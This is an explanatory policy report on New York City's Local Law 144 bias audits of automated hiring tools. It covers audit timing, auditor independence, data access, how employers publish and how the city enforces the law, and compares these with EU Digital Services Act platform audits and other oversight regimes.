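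A yearly audit schedule seems especially slow for tools built on general-purpose language models. The hiring vendor may rent the model from another company, which can update or withdraw it on its own timetable. The vendor can also change how the tool behaves by rewriting the model's instructions. If a vendor changed models every three months and followed the same audit timetable as Eightfold, it would release four or five versions between the end of the data and the end of the audit's year, and the audit's data would include none of them.

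Even so, a fixed period has two advantages over a change-based trigger. It catches changes nobody intended, such as a different mix of applicants after a new recruitment campaign. It is also easy to enforce, since anyone can compare the audit date with today's date. A regulator enforcing a change-based trigger would need to know when the model changed, and usually only the vendor knows that. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Department was not routinely checking even the yearly requirement, though it has agreed to start.

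Change-based triggers can also discourage improvements. If every update required a full audit, a vendor that found a disparity might wait until the next scheduled audit to fix it. If audits were required only at fixed intervals, however, a vendor could release a much worse model a month after passing one.

Gerchick and Akselrod, in *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing Is Key to Protecting Civil Rights*, call for audits that are "ongoing" and reflect how employers really use the tools, but don't propose a schedule. The best arrangement is probably to keep one year as the maximum interval between audits and require the quick comparison of old and new versions whenever the model changes. Small corrections would then need only that comparison, while a large shift in any group's results would lead to a full audit. Outsiders could check compliance only if each report identified the version it covered.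 Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits give the version number, the first-use date and the data period in a structured format.

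## Who carries out the audit, and what may they conclude?

New York lets an employer hire almost anyone to audit its tool. DCWP has no list of approved auditors, and its rule requires no licence, training or experience. An auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" and must also clear three bars in DCWP's final rule:

- The auditor must never have taken part in using, developing or distributing the tool.
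- During the audit, the auditor must not work for the vendor, or for an employer that uses the tool or wants to.
- During the audit, the auditor must not have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies.

Only the bar on auditors who were involved with the tool is permanent, so a vendor's bookkeeper who had nothing to do with it could apparently resign and start auditing it days later.

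*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that some employers initially ignored even these limits and had another of their own departments do the audit. The bar on employment plainly rules this out. The study is the main source on how auditors work under the law. The researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The researchers work mostly at two civil society research institutes, and some had commented on the draft rule.

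### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The employer or vendor picks and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else next year. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this an "external" audit and reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. By these definitions, Local Law 144 requires only an external audit.

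The rule doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client or stop the auditor from selling that client other services. The EU's Digital Services Act allows at most ten consecutive years. Two of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed contrasted the lack of limits on other services with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with, and two said that wider advisory work paid better than the audit. An auditor who hopes to sell a client advisory work has a reason not to upset it.

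Clients can also look for an auditor who will give them a favourable result, which accountants call opinion shopping. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that little prevents this in AI auditing. An auditor with stricter standards than the law requires may lose business to a less strict one. All six authors work for BABL AI, an auditing firm in this market.

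Because the law sets no passing mark, employers choosing an auditor would be looking for favourable choices of method. One auditor might publish a small group's low impact ratio and another might use the 2 percent exception to leave it out, and both would comply with the law. An employer that disliked a finished audit could also commission a second one, which would become the "most recent" and the only one it had to post.

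Nobody has measured how often employers shop around for a lenient auditor. Few of the organisations with reports for both 2023 and 2024 changed auditor, but an employer could have shopped around before its first report, and one that already has a lenient auditor has no reason to change.

Several interviewees thought that separating auditing from advice more strictly would make audits worse. One said that clients needed help managing their data before they could have a good audit. That is plausible, given how many audits lack applicants' race or sex, but helping a client keep better records is different from helping it improve its impact ratio. Two other interviewees believed auditors should never give advice, and refused to call themselves auditors because they gave it.

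### From contract to public summary

The rule prescribes the calculations but not how to carry out the audit. An engagement usually starts with a contract that specifies which tool the auditor will examine and for which use. Agreeing on these terms can be difficult, because the client may not think its software is an AEDT, or may doubt that the audit is worth the money. At BABL AI, the auditor then learns how the system works from a questionnaire or from interviews with the client's staff.

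The next step is to request the data, which the interviewed auditors described as the most troublesome. The legal duty falls on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and Local Law 144 doesn't require the vendor to hand them over. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Auditors often had to settle for a limited connection to the vendor's database. Some clients also shared little data until the first results suggested a problem, and then provided everything.

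Groves and colleagues focused on auditors, so the vendors' side is largely missing. Vendors have legitimate reasons for caution, because the records contain personal information and may reveal how a product works.

The auditor then cleans the data, which can involve removing duplicate applications, matching the employer's racial categories to the federal ones, setting aside people of unknown race or sex, and deciding what counts as being selected. Interviewees reported that some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the Department's ban. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. If it also assumed that half the people it selected were women, the impact ratio would be exactly 1 regardless of how the tool had treated men and women.

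The calculation is simple, but an auditor who does it correctly can still get the wrong answer if the data are incomplete. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 38 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.76. If the client's file omits ten rejected women, the auditor will find that 38 of 90 women advanced and report a ratio of 0.84. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the Department gives so little guidance on choosing data.

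Clients usually see a draft before anyone else does. The same interviewee compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from insisting that they must have sent the wrong data, to despair, to accepting the result. BABL AI's framework lets a client review the full report, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions. The Department's rule contains no such limit, so a client could also press for a different cut-off or gentler wording. Readers of the public summary would not know if this had happened, because neither the draft nor the full report has to be published.

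### What different levels of access can establish

A New York bias audit doesn't require the auditor to touch the tool. A file with each applicant's group and result is enough for every calculation in the rule. Other kinds of access answer different questions:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The client's own results and supporting documents | Whether the client's method and evidence support its results | Whether the underlying records are complete |
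| A file of applicants and outcomes | The correct rates and ratios for the people in the file | Whether the client left anyone out |
| Access to the vendor's database | Whether the file matches the system's records | Why the tool scored people as it did |
| The ability to run the tool on any input | How the tool responds to a particular change in an application | How the employer's real applicants fare |
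| The ability to test the tool's internal parts | Which part of the system produces a disparity | How recruiters use the scores |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access, which means being able to run the tool on inputs of their choice. Their main reason is that the results can then be attributed to the tool. If fewer women than men get interviews, the cause might be the software, a recruiter or a difference between the applicants. If an auditor resubmits résumés with only the names changed, and the scores consistently drop, the cause is the software. Black-box access also lets the auditor test a tool before anyone uses it, without seeing the vendor's code.

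Such tests complement the impact ratio but can't replace it. An auditor could also rerun the tool on a sample of past applications and check whether the scores match those in the client's file. This would reveal altered scores, but not missing applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues would go further where feasible. They mention one arrangement that lets auditors run any tests they like through a remote connection, without seeing the model's internal values. They found that the published audits did not typically state what access the auditor had. So a reader usually can't tell whether an auditor examined the vendor's system or only a spreadsheet.

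BABL AI's framework mostly relies on what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. The client tests its own tool and submits evidence, and the auditor checks that evidence, for example by watching the client repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues argue that this is cheaper for large companies and more independent, because an auditor who ran the tests would be judging their own work. They concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Whether indirect verification satisfies the Department's rule is debatable, because in the rule's résumé example the vendor only provides data and the independent auditor conducts the audit.

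### A small market

The 44 published reports came from 11 known auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 percent of them and BABL AI produced 16 percent, so these three firms account for 25 of the 44. DCI alone produced more than half of the 116 individual audits, so its methods can dominate any statistic that covers all the audits. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the auditor in about 3 percent of audits.

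The large management consultancies were absent from this market when Groves and colleagues did their interviews, although some offered audits under other laws. The people interviewed sold one or more of four services: preparing a company for an audit, doing the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else had done an audit properly.

Employers can have their own use of a tool audited instead of relying only on the vendor's audit. BABL AI audited Eightfold's matching model for the vendor, while another firm, BLDS, audited Morgan Stanley's use of an Eightfold model. An audit like Morgan Stanley's is more useful to job applicants because it covers how the employer they are applying to uses the tool.

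### What a "pass" means

Local Law 144 doesn't ask auditors for a conclusion, but some provide one anyway. Gerchick and colleagues give several examples:

- Warden AI's dashboard for the vendor Beamery used green, yellow and red to rate the results. Every result for the tool was green, but the audit used only test data.
- The vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.
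- BABL AI's reports on Eightfold's model stated that it had "passed" various standards, although race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

The researchers found no published BABL AI audit that had "failed" in any respect. The firm may be lenient, but there are other explanations. A vendor has no duty to post an audit of its own product, so it can keep a bad one private. BABL AI's procedure also lets the auditor ask for more evidence when a client falls short, which gives the client a chance to fix the problem before the audit ends.

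The company also means something narrower by a pass than most readers would assume. Lam and colleagues list 14 main criteria for audits under Local Law 144, of which eight concern disparate impact analysis, three governance and three risk assessment. The client has to define the tool and the data, disclose the impact ratios, test differences in selection rates for statistical significance, put someone in charge of the risk of disparate impact, and assess the tool's risks. None of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio. A tool could therefore pass because its owner had properly measured and documented a disparity, but an applicant who saw "passed" would probably conclude that there was none.

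Nine interviewees told Groves and colleagues that they considered the four-fifths rule flawed but had to deal with it to satisfy clients.

### A table of figures or an auditor's opinion?

Readers can check the arithmetic from a table of counts, rates and ratios alone, but they can't tell whether the client left out inconvenient records or whether the tool the table describes is the one the employer uses.

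An assurance opinion is meant to fill that gap. The auditor examines evidence that readers can't see and states whether the tool meets published criteria, much as a financial auditor does with a company's accounts. Lam and colleagues want the public report to show whether the tool met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The report can also include what the audit left out, a statement of independence, a summary of the work and the level of assurance. "Reasonable" assurance requires more evidence than "limited" assurance.

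Their criteria go well beyond what the law requires. Someone who only calculates ratios might never learn that recruiters rarely look past the first page of results. If the client's risk assessment mentions this, the auditor can ask whether the selection rate reflects who appeared on that page. Publishing criteria like the 14 above also lets readers judge how demanding they are.

AI auditing has no agreed vocabulary for its conclusions. A financial auditor can give a clean opinion, a qualified one with stated exceptions, or an adverse one, or can disclaim an opinion and explain why. When a tool's owner doesn't know the race or sex of most applicants, a disclaimer would usually be the most honest conclusion about the tool's effect on each group. A choice between "pass" and "fail" doesn't allow that conclusion, and Lam and colleagues warn that such a result may be hard to interpret without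 established norms.

The best report would contain both the figures and an opinion, because readers given only an opinion would have to trust an auditor whom the client chose. Gerchick and colleagues, who criticise the existing labels, also want auditors to reach a conclusion, provided that they follow clear guidelines and publish the guidelines with the audit.

### The auditors' case

Most of the auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues liked the law's aims but did not think it created an effective audit. One compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones possible. The auditors didn't write the rule, and they can't force a vendor to release data, make an employer publish the full report or stop anyone from using a biased tool.

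Some auditors also saw benefits that don't appear in the published tables. One said that audits had left companies with a single document describing their AI system, and another said that this encouraged staff outside the technical teams to have a say in how the company used AI. These are auditors' impressions of their own work, and nobody has checked whether applicants benefited. One interviewee said that job candidates and companies have very different needs, and did not think it was the auditor's job to satisfy both.

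The critics' main complaint, made by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, is that without common standards, a claim to have audited a system is difficult to verify and may do more harm than good. The auditors largely agree. Lam and colleagues use "audit-washing" for superficial audits that excuse or distract from the harms they should prevent, and think the lack of safeguards in their industry encourages it.

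### Qualifications and standards

Auditors in New York still need no accreditation in 2026. In 2024, Groves and colleagues found no pool of certified auditors, although a new body, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, intended to define standards. The non-profit ForHumanity and the engineering body IEEE had started training courses, but Lam and colleagues wrote that auditors still learned mostly on the job. Several organisations had published audit criteria, but none had been widely adopted. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues listed licensing and accreditation among the questions for future work.

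Auditors also disagree about what they need to know. In *NYC Local Law 144*, written about a year after enforcement began, DCI Consulting complains that in theory anyone can claim to be an independent auditor. The firm recommends industrial and organisational psychologists, who specialise in how employers select staff, and says expertise in machine learning has "no meaningful relevance" to these audits. DCI employs such psychologists. Lam and colleagues want technical or ethical expertise plus formal training in audit procedure, a description that closely fits BABL AI. Both have a point, because an auditor doesn't need expertise in machine learning to calculate an impact ratio but may well need it to test the tool directly.

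DCI also warns against auditors who combine data badly. But Gerchick and colleagues found unexplained duplicates and unusual comparators in DCI's own reports, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee a report that outsiders can follow.

Whoever writes the standards will face the same conflict of interest. Lam and colleagues warn that companies could shape standards to suit themselves. Shea Brown, one of Lam's co-authors, also co-wrote ForHumanity's report on bias audits under Local Law 144. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, where the people with practical experience are often the ones selling audits.

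Groves and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Accreditation would help employers find a competent auditor, but the client would still choose and pay the auditor. Lam and colleagues mention other remedies that address this dependence more directly, including banning auditors from selling other services to audit clients, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government select them.

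Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small, random share of audited systems by running each tool alongside its developers and auditors. If a regulator checked 5 percent of systems each year, a vendor that supplied false data every year would have about a 23 percent chance of facing a check within five years. That would deter cheating only if the penalty were large. The regulator would also need the skill to re-examine the systems. Timko and Schmidt report that the State Comptroller found even the Department's reviews of published audits inadequate.

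## How many employers publish, who checks, and what has changed as a result?

In October 2023, less than four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University started looking for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They searched 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, separate the employers that were advertising jobs in the city from those that were not:

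| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

After an hour of training, the students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked each document the students had flagged and emailed the employers, who sent two more audit reports in reply. The search may have missed other reports.

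The 5 percent describes the employers in the sample, not all employers in the city. Most of them had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample favours professional jobs over, say, retail. The researchers also added employers from a pilot search that had collected published audits, and this probably raised the share.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is limited evidence of noncompliance, because some of that software may only store and sort applications, and not every Fortune 500 company hires in New York.

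### What a missing report can mean

Neither study measures how many employers obey the law, because outsiders don't know how many needed an audit. If all 267 employers with jobs in the city used an AEDT, 14 reports would mean that 5 percent had published as required. If only 20 did, the share would be 70 percent.

This is what Wright and colleagues mean by "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows, not a halfway status for the employer, which either has or has not complied. The researchers list seven explanations for a missing report or notice, and the legal position differs for each:

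| Explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, though this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |
| It uses an AEDT but has not heard of the law | Yes |
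| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some or all may have been right, but an employer that had misread the definition would have given the same answer.

The count of publishers may include companies that had no duty to publish. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT. Other employers told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool whose output outweighs every other criterion.

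Only 11 employers published both an audit report and a notice. Two others published a notice, but the researchers could not find an audit report for either. Such cases are an obvious place for a regulator to start, because an employer that announces it is using an AEDT has effectively conceded that it needs an audit.

### Are employers hiding the bad audits?

In the interview study discussed earlier, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider it safer to publish nothing than to publish results that could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

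They also describe an employer that took its report down before the students began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not respond to the researchers, who note that it may have stopped using the tool in the city. But the rule requires a summary to stay up for six months after the last use, and enforcement had begun less than four months earlier. Removing the report was therefore a breach if the employer had used the tool at all after enforcement began.

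Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold. That puts about 98 percent at or above the threshold, although the study also gives the figure as 96 percent. Yet the auditors in the interview study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market break the rule.

These claims conflict less than they appear to, because a tool can have one low ratio among many that pass. About half the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain a low ratio, so many organisations publish unflattering figures. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it. The auditors' accounts are better evidence that it happens, though they don't show how often.

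### Who checks?

The Department has relied mainly on complaints and has received few. Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the number of complaints was not significant. She described an "education-first approach" and said the city had given the agency no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise when the law passed.

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls about AEDTs never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, and that the system did not record most of the calls as AEDT complaints.

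A low number of complaints is weak evidence that few employers break the law, because an applicant must first suspect a violation. That is difficult when the employer has sent no notice and its careers page looks the same whether or not it uses an AEDT. People could complain online, but the Comptroller found the instructions unclear.

The Department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could account for several violations, and nobody has established that all of them were real breaches.

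Both reviews covered only companies that had already posted something, so they could reveal bad audits but not employers that had ignored the law altogether. The Department took the 32 companies from Cornell's and the ACLU's published lists of companies with bias audits, which means the city relied on academics and campaigners to find the documents it was supposed to check.

DLA Piper explains that the Department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. The Department also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that it did not consistently consult that office when deciding whether a tool was an AEDT, either. The Department had little excuse for this, since it says it lacks technical expertise and had already arranged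 for the technology office to help.

This section relies for the Comptroller's findings on law firms and consultants who sell compliance services and may benefit if employers expect a crackdown. Timko and Schmidt, for example, work for DCI Consulting, a leading auditor under the law. But the sources agree on the main findings and also report the Department's side.

### The Department's reply

The Department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints from start to finish, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audit requirement and clarify how to file a complaint. It would also interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

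Timko and Schmidt list three things it declined to do:

- research why it receives so few complaints
- create a process for finding possible violations that nobody has complained about
- fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Based on the numbers, the Department can have refused only two recommendations outright. The third item may be the recommendation it accepted in part, because it said it might still review some of the cases.

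The refusals weaken the Department's main defence. An agency that investigates only complaints, and doesn't ask why they are rare, is unlikely to find evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it exists. Monitoring the yearly requirement will help with employers that have already posted an audit, but not with those that have never posted one, because they have no audit date to monitor.

The argument about resources is stronger. A small team has to choose between pursuing an employer that hasn't posted its impact ratios and, for example, one that hasn't paid wages, where the victims and their losses are easier to identify. Cases under Local Law 144 are also difficult to bring, because the Department must first prove how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output.

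Sources disagree on whether the law itself allows a more active approach. Wright and colleagues write that it gives the Department no proactive investigatory or discovery powers, while Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. Both may be right if Local Law 144 grants no special powers but lets the Department use those it already has. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, although it discusses this mainly in connection with consumer protection. Even without a subpoena, staff could check whether every employer that has posted a notice has also posted an audit.

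The size of the fine matters little as long as nobody checks whether employers comply. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming a $1,500 penalty every day. An employer with a 1 percent chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $5,475, which may be less than the price of an audit.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Department has become much more aggressive in other areas. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first months in office:

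- The city sued Motoclick, a food delivery platform, and its chief executive over couriers' pay.
- Other delivery platforms agreed to a settlement of more than $5 million, and one of them agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers.
- The Department won a judgment against an employment agency for charging job seekers illegal fees, with more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution.

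None of these cases concerns Local Law 144. Judging by the last case, the Department was willing to pursue employment agencies over fees. Local Law 144 covers agencies as well as employers, but Wright and colleagues found no audits from any agency in 2023.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. In the audit, the Comptroller described such actions as rare, which suggests there had been some, and criticised DCWP for not following up to check that companies had fixed the problems. Cunningham and Witt, writing in August 2026, describe the audit's findings but no later case. DCWP's public page on the law explains how to complain but lists no cases or outcomes.

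This could change soon. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale reports that the Department now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Employers may respond to these signs of capacity and intent before the first case.

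In September the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, a former head of the Department, announced bills that would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). Depending on their final text, the bills could place a duty on vendors of hiring tools, who have none under Local Law 144.

### Can publishing an audit change what companies do?

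It can, at least in the right conditions. The best-known example comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In early 2018, the Gender Shades study published error rates for products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first study had not named:

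| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to the named companies' original ones.

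This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The first study had not tested Amazon or Kairos, so their products might also have been improving from an even worse starting point. A company could also have tuned its software for that particular kind of photograph. Still, three companies quickly made large improvements on the exact weakness the study had publicised, and the publicity probably contributed.

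New York's audits lack most of what made that comparison effective. Gender Shades ran one test on competing products, so a buyer could see that Microsoft's made fewer mistakes than IBM's. Under Local Law 144, auditors use different applicants, jobs and cut-offs, so an employer choosing between two vendors can't tell whether the one with the higher impact ratio has the fairer tool. Each photograph in Gender Shades also had a correct answer, whereas an impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool made the wrong choice about anyone.

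Disclosure can also work through the applicants it is meant to inform. Wright and colleagues summarise research from other fields, which has found that disclosure and consent policies help some people in some circumstances at best, and can backfire. One experiment found that equal opportunity statements in job advertisements could reduce applications from minority job seekers.

Applicants in New York could act on an audit only if they found it, understood it and had somewhere better to apply. None of the 13 distinct reports in the Cornell search explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and auditors don't have to say that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Readers also have nothing to compare the tool with. An applicant who sees an impact ratio of 0.75 might sensibly prefer a human recruiter, but the recruiter's ratio could be 0.60, and no law requires the employer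 to publish it.

### What has changed in New York?

Wright and colleagues argue that, under the law as implemented, no one can tell whether it has reduced discrimination, either at individual employers or across the job market. Another year of audits did not solve the problem, because the reports lack the version numbers needed to tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool.

Some evidence shows changes that fall short of that goal. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using AEDTs for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Auditors have reported that clients now keep better records of their systems. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and ask whether they need the tools at all.

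Giving up a tool does not necessarily make hiring fairer, since the people who take over its work may be more or less biased than the tool. The decision also does not appear in the public record. The employer that stopped using AEDTs in the city has no audit to post, so an applicant looking at its careers page cannot distinguish it from an employer that is hiding a bad result.

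## What do other laws require to be published after an audit?

The European Union also makes companies commission yearly outside audits and publish the results. Its reports give an auditor's opinion on whether an online platform obeyed the law, whereas New York's give figures for each group of applicants. Other US states mostly require companies to notify the people affected, without requiring an outside audit. A court settlement with Meta, a federal testing programme for face recognition and a new White House accord also involve some kind of outside check.

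| Regime | Who checks | Against what standard | What becomes public | When | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | An auditor whom the employer or vendor hires | A set formula with no passing mark | Counts, rates and impact ratios | Before the employer uses the tool | The full report |
| EU platform audits | An auditor whom the platform hires | The platform's legal duties | The audit report and the platform's reply | Within three months of receiving the report | Passages that meet one of four grounds |
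| Meta housing settlement | A firm that Meta and the government agreed on | Numerical targets | The settlement and its targets | From 2022 | Meta's data on its users |
| NIST face recognition tests | A government body | Error rates, with no passing mark | Results for each named algorithm | As testing continues | The code and most photographs |
| White House accord | An auditor whom the company hires | Minimum standards due by January 31, 2027 | No publication date announced | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Not specified |

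### How the EU's platform audits work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to a list of services that each reach at least 45 million people in the EU a month, about a tenth of the population. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission, which enforces those rules, added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026. Article 37 requires each service on the list to have an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service met its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising, recommendations and the safety of children.

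The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as employers and vendors do in New York, but the auditor has much stronger rights. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform to give the auditor access to the necessary data, computer systems, test environments and staff, and bars it from influencing the auditor's methods or conclusions. Local Law 144 gives auditors no such rights, and some have struggled to get data from vendors.

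The standard is less independent than the access rights suggest, because the auditor's criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks. For example, the DSA requires platforms to tell users "without undue delay" what they decided about a complaint of illegal content. If a platform's benchmark is seven days and it always meets it, an auditor who thinks seven days is slow can comment on the benchmark and still conclude that the platform complied. The first reports do disclose some of these benchmarks, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts them among the useful disclosures.

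### What a DSA audit report contains

Every auditor has to fill in the same template. X's *Independent Audit* (2024), for instance, opens with the name of the service, the company behind it, a contact point and the scope of the audit. The regulation also requires the report to contain:

- the auditing firm's name, and the qualifications and tasks of each team member
- a declaration of the auditor's interests, with the contract attached
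- the methods, including the reasons for the size and selection of any sample
- a conclusion on each legal duty
- recommendations, with a timetable, for each duty where the conclusion is not fully positive.

New York does not require employers to publish any of this, including the auditor's name. But the DSA template has no equivalent of New York's table of results, so an auditor may conclude that a platform complied with a duty but give no figure that outsiders could recalculate.

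Each conclusion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, defined as a high but not absolute level of confidence, must explain why. The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same scale, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

Google (2025) objects to this rule. Its auditor, EY, found that Google's services had complied with 331 obligations, or 94 percent of those audited, yet every service received a negative overall opinion. The complaint is reasonable, because a platform with 70 obligations and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one would have only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding a negative opinion. Readers learn little from an overall grade that almost every platform fails, so they need the conclusions on each obligation.

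The DSA has better rules than New York about which dates an audit must cover. Each audit period must start where the previous one ended, so a platform can't leave a gap or keep resubmitting old evidence. Under the regulation, auditors must also take changes to the service into account when they choose samples.

### Deadlines and redactions

A platform must send its audit report to the Commission and a national regulator without undue delay, and publish it within three months of receiving it. It must also publish its own risk assessment and, if the auditor made recommendations, a report on how it responded. The first 19 services had to be audited by late August or early September 2024, so the public versions of the reports were due around the end of November.

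The wait is much longer for a newly listed service. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish the report. ChatGPT's first audit report should be due around December 2027, and the public may not see it until about March 2028.

A platform can remove information from the public version if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security weaknesses in the service, undermine public security or harm users. Under European Commission guidance, information is confidential only if a limited number of people know it, disclosing it is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in the information.

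The guidance asks platforms to black out text visibly, so that readers can see how much is missing. Platforms must justify each redaction to the regulators, though not to the public, and an unjustified redaction may breach the DSA. New York has no comparable process, because the full audit report can stay private.

### What the published rounds found

KPMG, an accounting firm that audits some of the platforms itself, has compared the first two rounds. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports the results:

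| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with at least one negative conclusion | 18 | At least 19 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

In the first round, only Wikipedia avoided a negative conclusion. In the second, Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. At least 19 of the 23 reports contain a negative conclusion, and the number may be higher because Compact gives overall opinions for only 21. The most common failure concerned the duty to tell people promptly about decisions on their complaints and how to challenge them. KPMG found a negative conclusion on this duty in 43 percent of the second-round reports.

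The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 percent may reflect better compliance, but it could also have other causes, since four more services published reports and two of the original 19 changed auditors. The percentages for each round add up to 100, which suggests that they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, the share of negative conclusions would fall when an auditor declined to judge a duty that a predecessor had marked as negative, even if the platform had changed nothing.

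Two further services, Temu and XNXX, had not published audits by December 2025, according to KPMG. Anyone can notice such an absence because the Commission publishes a list of the services that need an audit, whereas outsiders usually can't tell whether a New York employer was due for one. Neither service was necessarily late. The Commission listed Temu on May 31, 2024, so its publication deadline could have been as late as the end of December 2025. XNXX was listed on July 10, so its deadline could have been as late as February 2026.

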